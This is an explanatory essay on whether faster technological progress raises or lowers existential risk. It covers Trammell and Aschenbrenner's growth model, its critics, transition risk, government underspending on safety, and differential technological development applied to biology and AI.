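When gamma is above 1, the ceiling on welfare also limits the value of the future, v, to at most 1 / [ρ × (gamma − 1)], where ρ is the discount rate. As consumption grows, C^(1 − gamma) shrinks by a steady percentage each year. The hazard rate shrinks with it, so X is finite and humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

When gamma is exactly 1, the numerator is always 1 and v grows linearly. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for its sum over time to be finite. When gamma is below 1, people value extra consumption enough that they never stop taking risks for it. The numerator and denominator grow at the same rate in the long run, so the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero.

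None of this depends on the planner caring about distant generations. With gamma above 1, even a very impatient planner eventually adopts enough safety measures, although impatience delays those measures and raises the risk in the meantime.

When gamma is below 1, growth can make catastrophe come much sooner without changing its eventual probability, because catastrophe is certain either way. With gamma at 0.5 and the other values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate settles at 0.5% a year, so humanity could expect to last about another 200 years. If technology stopped at today's level, with a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last over 900 years.

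### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a discount rate of 2%, growth of 2% a year, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. They start the model in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treat year 75 as the present. They choose the starting level of technology so that a year of life is now worth about four years' consumption, roughly in line with a recent estimate for the United States.

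With these values, giving up 1% of consumption today would lower welfare by about twice as much as the extra safety would raise it, so the planner spends nothing on safety. The loss and the gain become equal in about 25 years. Solving the equations forward from today gives the following path.

| Years from now | Share of potential consumption given up for safety | Consumption, compared with today | Hazard rate per year | Chance of survival so far |
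|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% | 100% |
| 25 | 0 | 1.6 times | 0.18% | 97% |
| 100 | 61% | 2.9 times | 0.12% | 86% |
| 200 | 89% | 6 times | 0.08% | 78% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 66 times | 0.02% | 69% |
| For ever | Approaches 100% | No limit | Approaches 0 | 65% |

The time of perils in this simulation is very long. After the peak, the hazard rate falls by about 0.5% a year at first and by 0.4% a year in the long run. At the long-run rate, it takes more than 170 years to halve. Less than a tenth of the total risk comes before the peak, and half of the total lies more than 160 years ahead.

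The planner spends nothing on safety for the first 25 years, then starts suddenly, and by year 100 spends well over half of what society could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the sudden start is unappealing, since actual spending on safety has grown from almost nothing while the hazard rate has arguably risen. They show that a small change to the formula, which makes the first bit of safety very cheap, removes the sudden start without changing the long-run results.

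To measure the effect of speed, they suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead today, which raises A by about 22%. Society then skips the next ten years of the hazard curve, over which the hazard sums to about 0.011. This multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it from 65% to about 65.7%.

The gain of 0.7 percentage points appears only in the long run. Immediately after the leap, the hazard rate is 22% higher because society is ten years closer to the peak. The same equations imply that, for roughly the next hundred years, the society that leaps is slightly less likely to have survived to any given date, by up to half a percentage point. Someone who cared mainly about people now alive could therefore accept the model and still oppose the leap.

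Stagnation has a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, a participant objected that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. In the simulation, a society that stopped at today's technology would be more likely than the growing society to still exist at any point in roughly the first 270 years. After 500 years it would have a 58% chance of having survived, compared with 69% for the growing society, and after a thousand years 34% compared with 66%. The objection therefore holds only for the next few centuries, though a higher peak would extend that period.

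If technology grows too slowly, humanity can be as certain to face eventual catastrophe as if it did not grow at all. Suppose technology rises in proportion to t^k, where t is time, so that its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With the simulation's values, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if k is above 5. If technology rose in a straight line (k = 1), people would keep getting richer and the planner would keep spending on safety, but risk would not fall fast enough to give humanity that chance.

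The results are also sensitive to β, which measures how well safety spending works. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut that decade's risk of catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Cutting risk by 5% with about 0.06% of world consumption implies a β of at least 86, while the simulation uses 2. With a β of 87, the hazard rate would fall by about 1% a year in the long run, more than twice as fast as in the simulation, and an ideal planner would already be spending heavily. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to support their assumption that β is above 1, and warn that it cannot show whether β is constant.

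In the model, a more patient planner lowers risk more than faster growth does. Far in the future, a 22% higher level of technology lowers the hazard rate by about 4%. A proportionally similar reduction in the planner's discount rate, from 2% to about 1.6%, lowers it by about 15%. With these values of α and β, technology would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 version

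The argument has changed considerably since Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone, in 2019. In that draft people produce two kinds of goods: consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H, such as pollution controls and laboratory protection. They can work in either sector as producers or as scientists. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε / H^β,

where ε measures how dangerous consumption is and β now measures how well safety goods work. Both C and H are totals for the whole world, because a nuclear winter depends on the number of bombs and not on the number per person.

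If C and H both double, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(ε − β), so the effect of growth on risk depends on the difference between ε and β. When ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if society never raises the share of resources it devotes to safety. When ε is moderately larger, keeping that share fixed leads to disaster, but a planner who moves more and more people into the safety sector can produce a Kuznets curve. When ε is much larger and research has steeply diminishing returns, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe. Population grows steadily in this model, so total consumption rises even if each person's consumption does not, and safety technology cannot improve fast enough to compensate.

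Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined the 2020 version in a series of online posts and questioned its hazard formula. Whether humanity could survive depended on ε and β, which the formula held constant. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, Holness-Tofts suggested letting them change, since people might, for example, grow wiser for reasons unrelated to wealth. The formula also treated all consumption goods as equally dangerous, so people in the model could not discover that a product was dangerous and stop making it. Nobody knows how large ε and β are. Estimating them from history would require a record of the chance of human-caused extinction, which Holness-Tofts considered nearly impossible to obtain.

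The December 2024 version answers part of this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner dropped the two sectors and the growing population, and showed in an appendix that their main result about speed does not depend on the exact formula. In this more general version, the effects of technology and safety spending can vary over time, and some new technologies can make the world safer by themselves. If the planner has a chance of surviving forever, an acceleration improves that chance as long as the hazard rate responds at least as strongly to x as to A and some milder conditions hold.

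It is much less certain that there is any chance of surviving for ever. If α and β are equal, for instance, the probability is zero even under the best policy. The 2019 version of the model allowed for unavoidable doom, but the main 2024 model excludes it by requiring β to be larger than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner justify this by arguing that if doom is unavoidable, speed makes no difference to the chance of catastrophe. That is a good reason to ignore the case when deciding how fast to go, but it is not evidence that β is larger than α.

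The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people usually assert the time of perils without explaining why it should end. The explanation matters because if the risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 in every century, humanity would survive about five more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk completely would add only one. According to *Summary*, an online account of one of his papers, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. But he points out that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. For example, if a single laboratory can make a deadly pathogen, the risk depends little on how much everyone else consumes.

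Holness-Tofts offered a partial defence of the older formula, arguing that knowledge printed in an academic paper does no direct damage and that a civilisation that knew how to build nuclear weapons but never built any would be quite safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It includes technology directly, since the hazard rate rises with A when x is constant. But it also assumes that a society willing to give up enough consumption can make the hazard rate as low as it likes. Someone who fears that a few people with cheap equipment could defeat any amount of safety spending will not accept that assumption.

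In the discussion under his essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad added that Aschenbrenner had explained why safety research would lower the risk, but had simply made a fast enough decline a condition of the result. Referring to this condition as (b), Thorstad wrote, "if (b) isn't true, we're toast". The 2024 version instead derives the rate of decline from how people value consumption and how well safety spending works. It still needs gamma above 1, β above α and growth that does not slow too much.

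Trammell and Aschenbrenner can also rely on their model without policy. If the danger never ends, which Thorstad thinks is possible, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. His doubts therefore don't support slowing down to avoid catastrophe altogether, though they could support slowing down to delay it.

The December 2025 version makes a more qualified claim about speed. An earlier draft of the 2024 paper stated that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In the 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say instead that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Their explanation, quoted in the business newsletter commentary *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), is that if running more experiments at once raises the hazard rate more than proportionally, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk. The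 safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. On this version, speeding up lowers total risk only if current growth is below the safest rate.

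## When faster progress raises total risk in the same model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on where the risk comes from and on whether safety measures keep up with technology. Under different assumptions about either, faster progress makes an eventual catastrophe more likely in much the same model.

### Risk from development itself

In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft questioned the model using two extreme cases. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard rate would stay constant in the model, but the reader expected it to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. If society went through all its remaining growth in an instant, this would be almost perfectly safe in the model, but the reader thought it would be very risky.

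Both intuitions concern transition risk. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, s, which is the amount of new technology developed per year:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × s^ζ × x^β.

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of potential consumption that people consume. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. Setting ζ to 0 gives the original formula.

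Suppose society doubles its speed and x stays the same. The hazard rate is multiplied by 2^ζ, but society gets through the same technologies in half the time, so the total risk from them is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, the effects cancel, as they do in Jones's models. Acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. A value above 1 would make sense if simultaneous experiments interact, or if running many at once keeps scientists from learning from one before starting the next.

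A planner who is already giving up consumption for safety would respond to the extra danger by giving up more. With ζ = 1 and the simulation's values of β = 2 and γ = 1.5, doubling the speed would otherwise double the hazard rate, so the planner cuts consumption by a further 24%, which removes 43% of the hazard. The hazard rate ends up only 15% higher than before and lasts half as long, so the total risk from this stretch of technology falls by 43%.

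More generally, once the planner has responded, the hazard rate at each level of technology is proportional to s raised to the power

ζ × (gamma − 1) / (β + gamma − 1).

Acceleration lowers cumulative risk if this power is below 1, which means that

ζ < 1 + β / (gamma − 1).

With the simulation's values the threshold is 5.

| ζ | Effect of doubling speed on total risk, x unchanged | Effect of doubling speed on total risk, planner responds |
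|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls by 50% | Falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Falls by 46% |
| 1 | No change | Falls by 43% |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 38% |
| 2 | Doubles | Falls by 34% |

These figures are for a brief acceleration. A longer one could also change how valuable the planner expects the future to be, and therefore how carefully they protect it. In the original model, faster growth always made the future more valuable, but it might not when development itself is dangerous.

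A higher gamma lowers the threshold, to only 2 when gamma is 3 and β is 2. This is surprising, since a high gamma made survival more likely in the original model. It happens because, when gamma is high, each cut in consumption makes the next one much more painful, so the planner sacrifices only a little more in response to an acceleration.

The higher threshold also applies only once the planner starts giving up consumption for safety. Until then, x and the threshold are both 1. In the simulation, the planner does not start for another 25 years, so a brief acceleration today would lower cumulative risk only if ζ were below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ, which seems hard to do from a history without existential catastrophes.

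### Why the higher threshold is fragile

In the formula, safety spending protects against every current experiment at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with two experiments, taking ζ as 1 and β as roughly 1. Halving the risk of each experiment requires halving consumption for two periods if scientists run them one after the other, but for only one period if they run them together.

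Some safety measures work like this. A programme that tests wastewater for new pathogens reduces the danger from every biology laboratory in the area, whether there are two or twenty. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so running two experiments at the same time saves nothing on safety, and buying both sets of equipment in the same year may be harder than spreading the cost.

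Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the savings, and they call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. They think that in other plausible models a planner's response would probably not be enough to make acceleration safer. The threshold of 5 is therefore weak evidence about the real world. It shows that a good enough safety policy can change whether acceleration raises total risk, but not that actual policies do.

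### The safest speed

With transition risk alone, permanently stopping technological development is safest, because the hazard rate then falls to zero. With state risk alone, faster development is always safer. With both, the safest growth rate can lie in between. In the passage quoted by 2PM, it can be finite but stays above zero.

How far above zero the risk-minimizing speed is depends on the mix of state risk and transition risk. If ζ is 2, safety policy does not change, and today's total hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the risk of advancing technology by a given amount is lowest at the speed where the two risks contribute equally to the hazard rate.

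| State risk per year | Transition risk per year at today's speed | Safest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.01% | 3 times today's |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | Today's |
| 0.02% | 0.08% | Half of today's |
| 0.001% | 0.099% | A tenth of today's |

All four worlds have a positive safest speed, but in the last, humanity should slow down by 90%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in the abstract of the 2025 version that consumption and cumulative risk don't trade off below the safest rate. Someone who thinks most of today's danger comes from developing AI could accept the whole argument and conclude that the world is already well above that rate.

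Jones's conclusion that a rich enough society should give up research also depends on ζ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, with gamma above 1 and no way to buy safety, a planner would stop research for good when ζ is exactly 1, but not when it is slightly higher or lower. Society can develop a range of technologies so quickly that it runs almost no risk if ζ is below 1, or so slowly that each new technology carries almost no risk if ζ is above 1. So if rushing makes development more dangerous, a very slow pace is better than a complete halt in this model.

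### Safety measures that do not speed up

Even without transition risk, faster progress can be dangerous if it brings new hazards forward but not the protection against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. The hazard rate is A × x, and x falls on a fixed schedule, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². The fall in x represents laws, institutions and tools that make the world safer over time, however fast technology moves.

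If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k − 2). The total hazard over all future time is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1. An acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above 1 therefore reduces the chance of surviving forever from a positive number to zero.

The same example works on a more realistic timescale. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year, and safety measures alone would cut it to a quarter of its initial level by year 50 and a ninth by year 100. By year 100, technology reaches 1.7 times today's level in the slow society, where k is 0.5, and 5.2 times in the fast society, where k is 1.5.

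| Years from now | Slow society: chance of survival so far | Fast society: chance of survival so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 27% |
| For ever | 90% | 0 |

The hazard rate falls in both societies. In the fast one, it takes 150 years to halve and another 600 to halve again. This decline is so slow that the hazard rate's sum over time is infinite. After the start, the fast society always has more dangerous technology than the slow one but the same protection.

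In the main model this cannot happen, because the planner adjusts safety measures to whatever technology exists. In reality, some protection probably keeps pace with technology and some does not. Better biology brings faster vaccines as well as new pathogens, but treaties, courts and trust between rival governments may take about as long to build however quickly laboratories work. The case for faster progress weakens as the share of protection that develops independently of technology grows.

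A smaller exception is a jump in technology followed by a long stall. When technology grows at a steady 2% a year, raising its level by 22% is the same as leaping ten years ahead. But if technology is about to stand almost still for a century, a small boost now leaves society slightly more advanced, and slightly more at risk, for the whole century, and saves only a little time once growth resumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that such a boost can raise cumulative risk even when policy is ideal.

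### Governments that pay too little or too late

The planner in the model spends on safety until the last unit of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the reduction in risk it pays for. Governments probably spend far less than this. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) uses the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and argues that the United States is "seriously underspending".

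The estimate mentioned earlier is for a ten-year, $400 billion package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. It is an estimate that the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Many such catastrophes would not be existential.

Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. It would still be worth $646 billion if it all arrived at the end of the decade and the government discounted it at 7% a year. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider better, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20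 times the costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not depend on concern for distant generations.

The 0.1-point reduction is the weak point because it is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would still pay for itself if the true reduction were about 0.06 points.

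Underspending on safety does not by itself overturn the result about speed. A government that valued survival at a tenth of its true worth would behave much like an impatient planner. With the simulation's parameter values, it would eventually accept a hazard rate about six times the ideal one. But it would still spend more on safety as the country grew richer, and faster progress would bring the safer years sooner.

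A government that never responds is much more dangerous. In the simulation, keeping x at 1 for ever gives the following results.

| Years from now | Ideal policy, technology grows 2% a year | No safety policy, 2% growth | No safety policy, 1% growth | No safety policy, technology stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 71% | 83% | 90% |
| 200 | 78% | 6% | 50% | 81% |
| 500 | 69% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 58% |

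Without any safety policy, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, however fast technology progresses, so acceleration does not change its overall probability. But acceleration brings the catastrophe much closer and leaves governments less time to change their minds.

Acceleration can also raise the eventual risk if governments do start acting, but on a date that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose governments ignore the danger for 75 years and then follow the ideal policy. A ten-year leap today would make the hazard rate 22% higher throughout those 75 years, which adds about 0.04 to cumulative risk. The leap also skips ten years of the safer period afterwards, but that subtracts only about 0.013. The chance of surviving forever therefore falls from about 60% to about 59%. In this example, the leap improves that chance only if governments start acting within about 40 years.

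Rivalry between states could cause either kind of failure. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of falling behind or being conquered can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". This fear persists even though people value safety more as they get richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of faster progress, but they argue that slowing down helps only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the advantage of reaching a richer and more careful future sooner. Shulman and Thornley's evidence supports "severe" better than "lasting", because it shows that governments spend too little now but not whether they will catch up.

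### Does pollution really fall as countries grow richer?

The closest thing to a test of whether they will is research on the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow. Researchers have studied it for decades.

The idea that emissions eventually fall as incomes rise has some support for carbon dioxide. Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025), in *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies*, suggest three reasons this might happen: economies shift to different industries, technology improves, and people come to care more about the environment. Using data on about 190 countries from 1989 to 2022, they find that emissions rise with income up to about $25,000 a person.

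Other studies reach different conclusions. *Beyond Income* (2026), a study of energy intensity, industrialisation and carbon dioxide emissions, reports that earlier estimates of the turning point vary by orders of magnitude, depending on the pollutant and the statistical method. It cites a large 2007 meta-analysis by Li and colleagues that found no robust evidence of a curve for greenhouse gases. A 2021 review by Saqib and Benhmad found that researchers were still divided.

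The weak record on greenhouse gases matters most here because existential risk has the same structure. Smoke from a local factory mainly harms people who can vote for cleaner air, but the damage from carbon dioxide spreads across the world, so each country bears only a small part of the harm it causes. Likewise, a country that pays to make a dangerous technology safer protects everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the job to others.

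Even a clear curve for carbon dioxide would be limited evidence about existential risk. Emissions can fall in a rich country because factories move to a poorer one, which would not reduce a danger to the whole planet. A government can also correct its policy after decades of rising emissions, but not after an existential catastrophe. However, a government might act more firmly against extinction than against a few degrees of warming. The evidence gives some reason to expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but little reason to expect them to do so in time.

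### No case against regulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject reading their model as an argument against limits on AI. They mention that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a response to calls for heavy AI regulation, might imply that x should never fall far below 1. If that is the view, they write, "it is not for reasons presented in this paper".

Their model points towards much stricter regulation. Faster progress helps largely because it leads governments to severely restrict dangerous technologies sooner, and in the simulation people eventually give up almost everything they could consume. In a more general version of the model, the best policy can be strict enough to end consumption growth while technology continues to advance. Weakening safety rules on the basis of this result would remove one of the reasons it holds.

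They also do not claim that every advance is welcome, since their result covers only a balanced acceleration. They conclude that people who care only about long-term survival should "often cheer technological advances" and should support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow overall progress.

### An acceleration that brings its own danger

In the simulation, the ten-year leap lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not compare this reduction with the danger of the leap itself. If whatever causes the leap adds a one-off chance of catastrophe greater than about 1.1%, it raises total risk.

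The break-even point is roughly proportional to the present hazard rate. It would be about 2% at a hazard rate of 0.18% a year, the rate implied by Ord's estimate for the century, and about 0.1% at a rate of 0.01% a year. A person who thinks the world is already very dangerous should therefore accept more risk to get through the danger quickly.

Only the risk that faster progress adds counts against it. Suppose advanced AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever people build it. Building it ten years sooner moves that risk forward without increasing it, and still lowers total risk by shortening exposure to other dangers. But if rushing means less testing, and raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to more than about 11%, this fairly small loss of care cancels the benefit of building it ten years sooner.

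Bringing a risk forward can still do harm, even if the probability of catastrophe stays the same. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares hurrying towards a deadly invention to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

If humanity's end has a fixed date, advancing all progress by a year instead replaces a present year with an extra year like the final one. Suppose the final year would be ten times as good as a present year. The advance then gains the value of nine present years if the date is fixed, and loses the value of one if the end also comes a year earlier. It is worthwhile on average if the chance of a fixed date is above 10%.

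In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, surviving "for ever" means avoiding every catastrophe of human origin. A civilisation that did so would eventually fall to a natural catastrophe, on a date that progress does not bring closer. To the extent that an acceleration makes such survival more likely, it therefore also avoids Ord's objection. Ord says he is not arguing that progress is bad, and describes himself as "a natural optimist".

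## Speeding up protective technology while slowing dangerous technology

Governments and companies fund some fields and restrict others, so they influence the order in which inventions arrive as well as the overall pace. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed using this influence deliberately to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He called this approach differential technological development.

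Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage, but one violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. He therefore wanted defences to come first. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying new biological weapons for as long as possible. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the online post *Differential technological development*, makes the same point about technology in general, saying that it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context".

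According to Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, the idea of speeding up protective technology while slowing dangerous technology circulated for years mainly within a small community. Their working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), turned it into a principle for research funders and regulators. Applying the principle requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

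Their main precedent is clean energy. Solar power protects the climate by replacing fossil fuels, and governments supported it long before it could compete on price. Sandberg, who co-wrote the working paper, reports in the book chapter *Differential Technology Development* that the price of solar modules falls by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles. Ten doublings would cut the price by almost 90%. Protective technology can also make a dangerous technology harder to misuse, as code locks do for nuclear weapons, or limit the harm it does, as seat belts do for cars.

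Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds a political condition in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He wants defences that work without a powerful central authority, because such an authority can cause disasters itself or use the need for protection to take permanent control. The title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". As an example, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. People update the software on their pocket air testers to detect it, buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from open instructions. The outbreak dies out even though only 60% of people follow the basic precautions.

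### Two technologies growing at different speeds

The balance between protective and dangerous technology can matter more than their overall speed, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year multiplied by the level of danger and divided by the level of protection. Both levels start at 1, and danger grows by 2% a year while protection grows by 2.5%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any published model.

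The hazard rate then falls by 0.5% of its value each year, and the cumulative risk is

X = 0.001 / (growth rate of protection − growth rate of danger) = 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2.

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−0.2), or 82%.

| Growth of danger | Growth of protection | Cumulative risk | Survival over 100 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.2 | 92.4% | 82% |
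| 4% | 5% | 0.1 | 93.9% | 90% |
| 2.25% | 2.5% | 0.4 | 91.5% | 67% |
| 2% | 2.75% | 0.13 | 93.2% | 88% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | No limit | 90.5% | 0 |

Doubling both growth rates helps because it doubles the gap between them. But adding a quarter of a percentage point to the growth rate of danger more than cancels the benefit of the doubling. All five cases look much alike over the first century.

The effect of a single jump in technology also depends on which technology jumps. If protective and dangerous technology both jump ten years ahead, the chance of surviving forever rises by less than one percentage point. If only protective technology jumps, the chance rises by almost four points, and if only dangerous technology does, it falls by about three and a half. The earlier example in which safety measures follow a fixed calendar is an extreme case of dangerous technology jumping ahead alone.

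The calculation optimistically assumes that protective technology grows faster than dangerous technology from the start. If dangerous technology grew faster, catastrophe would be certain, and doubling both growth rates would bring it sooner. Nobody has measured either rate in the real world.

### Does AI safety need more calendar time?

In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He expected it to be dangerous, but thought people would have to face that danger at some point anyway. If superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help design defences against self-replicating machines, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

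The argument depends on superintelligence helping defenders more than attackers, which Michael Nielsen finds far from obvious. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. He wonders whether such labels simply reflect current worries, since the public was more concerned about nanotechnology in 2002 and is more concerned about AI now. Still, he finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate defences.

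Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that even ordinary economic growth could speed up unfriendly AI more than "friendly" AI, which reliably does what is good for people. He pictured the two in a race. He thought safety research consisted largely of insights that build on one another, so extra researchers could not speed it up much, whereas developers of unfriendly AI could more easily divide the work, combine the pieces and use computing power to make up for gaps in understanding.

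Suppose safety requires ten discoveries, each of which takes three years and depends on the one before. Solving the safety problem will then take 30 years, however many people work on it. Suppose building a dangerous AI takes 4,000 researcher-years of work, which can be split among any number of people. A hundred researchers would finish in 40 years, ten years after the safety problem is solved. If a richer economy pays for two hundred, they would finish in 20 years, when the safety researchers have made only six of their ten discoveries.

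Yudkowsky's conclusion can hold even if growth also speeds up safety research. In the two-technology example, a boom that makes dangerous technology grow 10% faster raises total risk unless it makes protective technology grow at least 8% faster. Yudkowsky didn't recommend trying to cause a recession, since he thought any attempt would have very little effect and many of the ways to do it would be risky. He asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid or seize chances to raise growth.

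Readers of Yudkowsky's post questioned whether safety research was the more sequential of the two. One pointed out that the chip industry had plenty of money while safety research had very little, so extra funding might go further in safety. Others thought a stagnant economy would make people less cooperative and more willing to take technological risks. These objections, like much of Yudkowsky's argument, are guesses about how societies behave.

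General growth may also matter little either way. People create most of the problems that could permanently change their future, so faster progress brings forward both the problems and the solutions, and the outcome depends on their relative speed. The ten-year leaps above fit this view, since moving both technologies forward changes the result much less than moving one. But speed matters more than this view implies if existing technologies already pose a large state risk.

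AI that does research could weaken Yudkowsky's premise. If an AI system can solve a three-year problem in three months, even discoveries that must be made one after another take less calendar time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought in 2025, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring very rapid technological development. It notes that in early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and that about two years later they outscored experts with doctorates. *Preparing for launch*, an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes exponential improvement in AI's coding, mathematics and scientific analysis.

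With these gains, AI will probably speed up safety research, but capability researchers can use the same systems, so the risk falls only if safety research speeds up more. The IFP essay warns that AI won't by default neutralise the risks it creates, and calls on the United States to speed up defensive technologies deliberately. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts that safety and capability research are separate, arguing that much work on making AI follow human intentions also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. For instance, a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to someone designing a weapon.

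Buterin considers short timelines the most compelling objection to his proposal. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the defences he describes, so the development of dangerous AI also has to slow down. His preferred first step is legal liability. Besides users and developers of AI, he would consider holding the owners of computers or laboratory equipment liable if an AI took over their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's computing power temporarily.

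### Telling protection from danger

Any policy of this kind requires someone to decide which technologies are protective, and this can be hard to judge. Many analysts of President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles, argued that a country with such a shield would fear retaliation less and so might be more willing to attack first. Nielsen lists similar doubts about brain implants, which might help people keep up with AI or give companies and governments power over people's minds. He thinks vaccines are protective on balance, although an attacker that had vaccinated its own population could release a disease more safely.

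Even supporters of differential development disagree about surveillance. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, and Buterin's objections to central control support that view. The disagreement is partly about whether terrorists or governments are the greater threat, which technical knowledge won't settle.

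Experts have also misjudged technologies they knew well. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it to design a stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one long before they built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Gradual progress also helps, since people can watch what weaker versions do. Quantum computers are easier to prepare for because the threat is very specific. A powerful enough machine could break most current encryption, so Google, the US National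 Security Agency and others are working to replace it in advance.

### Can anyone slow a field down?

Sandberg's survey of past restrictions finds that none was completely effective. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy the code across borders. A 1996 law stopped federal funding for most research on embryonic stem cells, but private funders and individual states paid for it instead. Restrictions on nuclear weapons have worked better, because the materials are rare and the facilities are large. In 1995, countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them.

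Restrictions tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when a single authority can enforce the rules. Training the strongest AI models takes enormous data centres, but demand is high, many companies and countries compete, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they recommend also preparing society for the capabilities that spread anyway.

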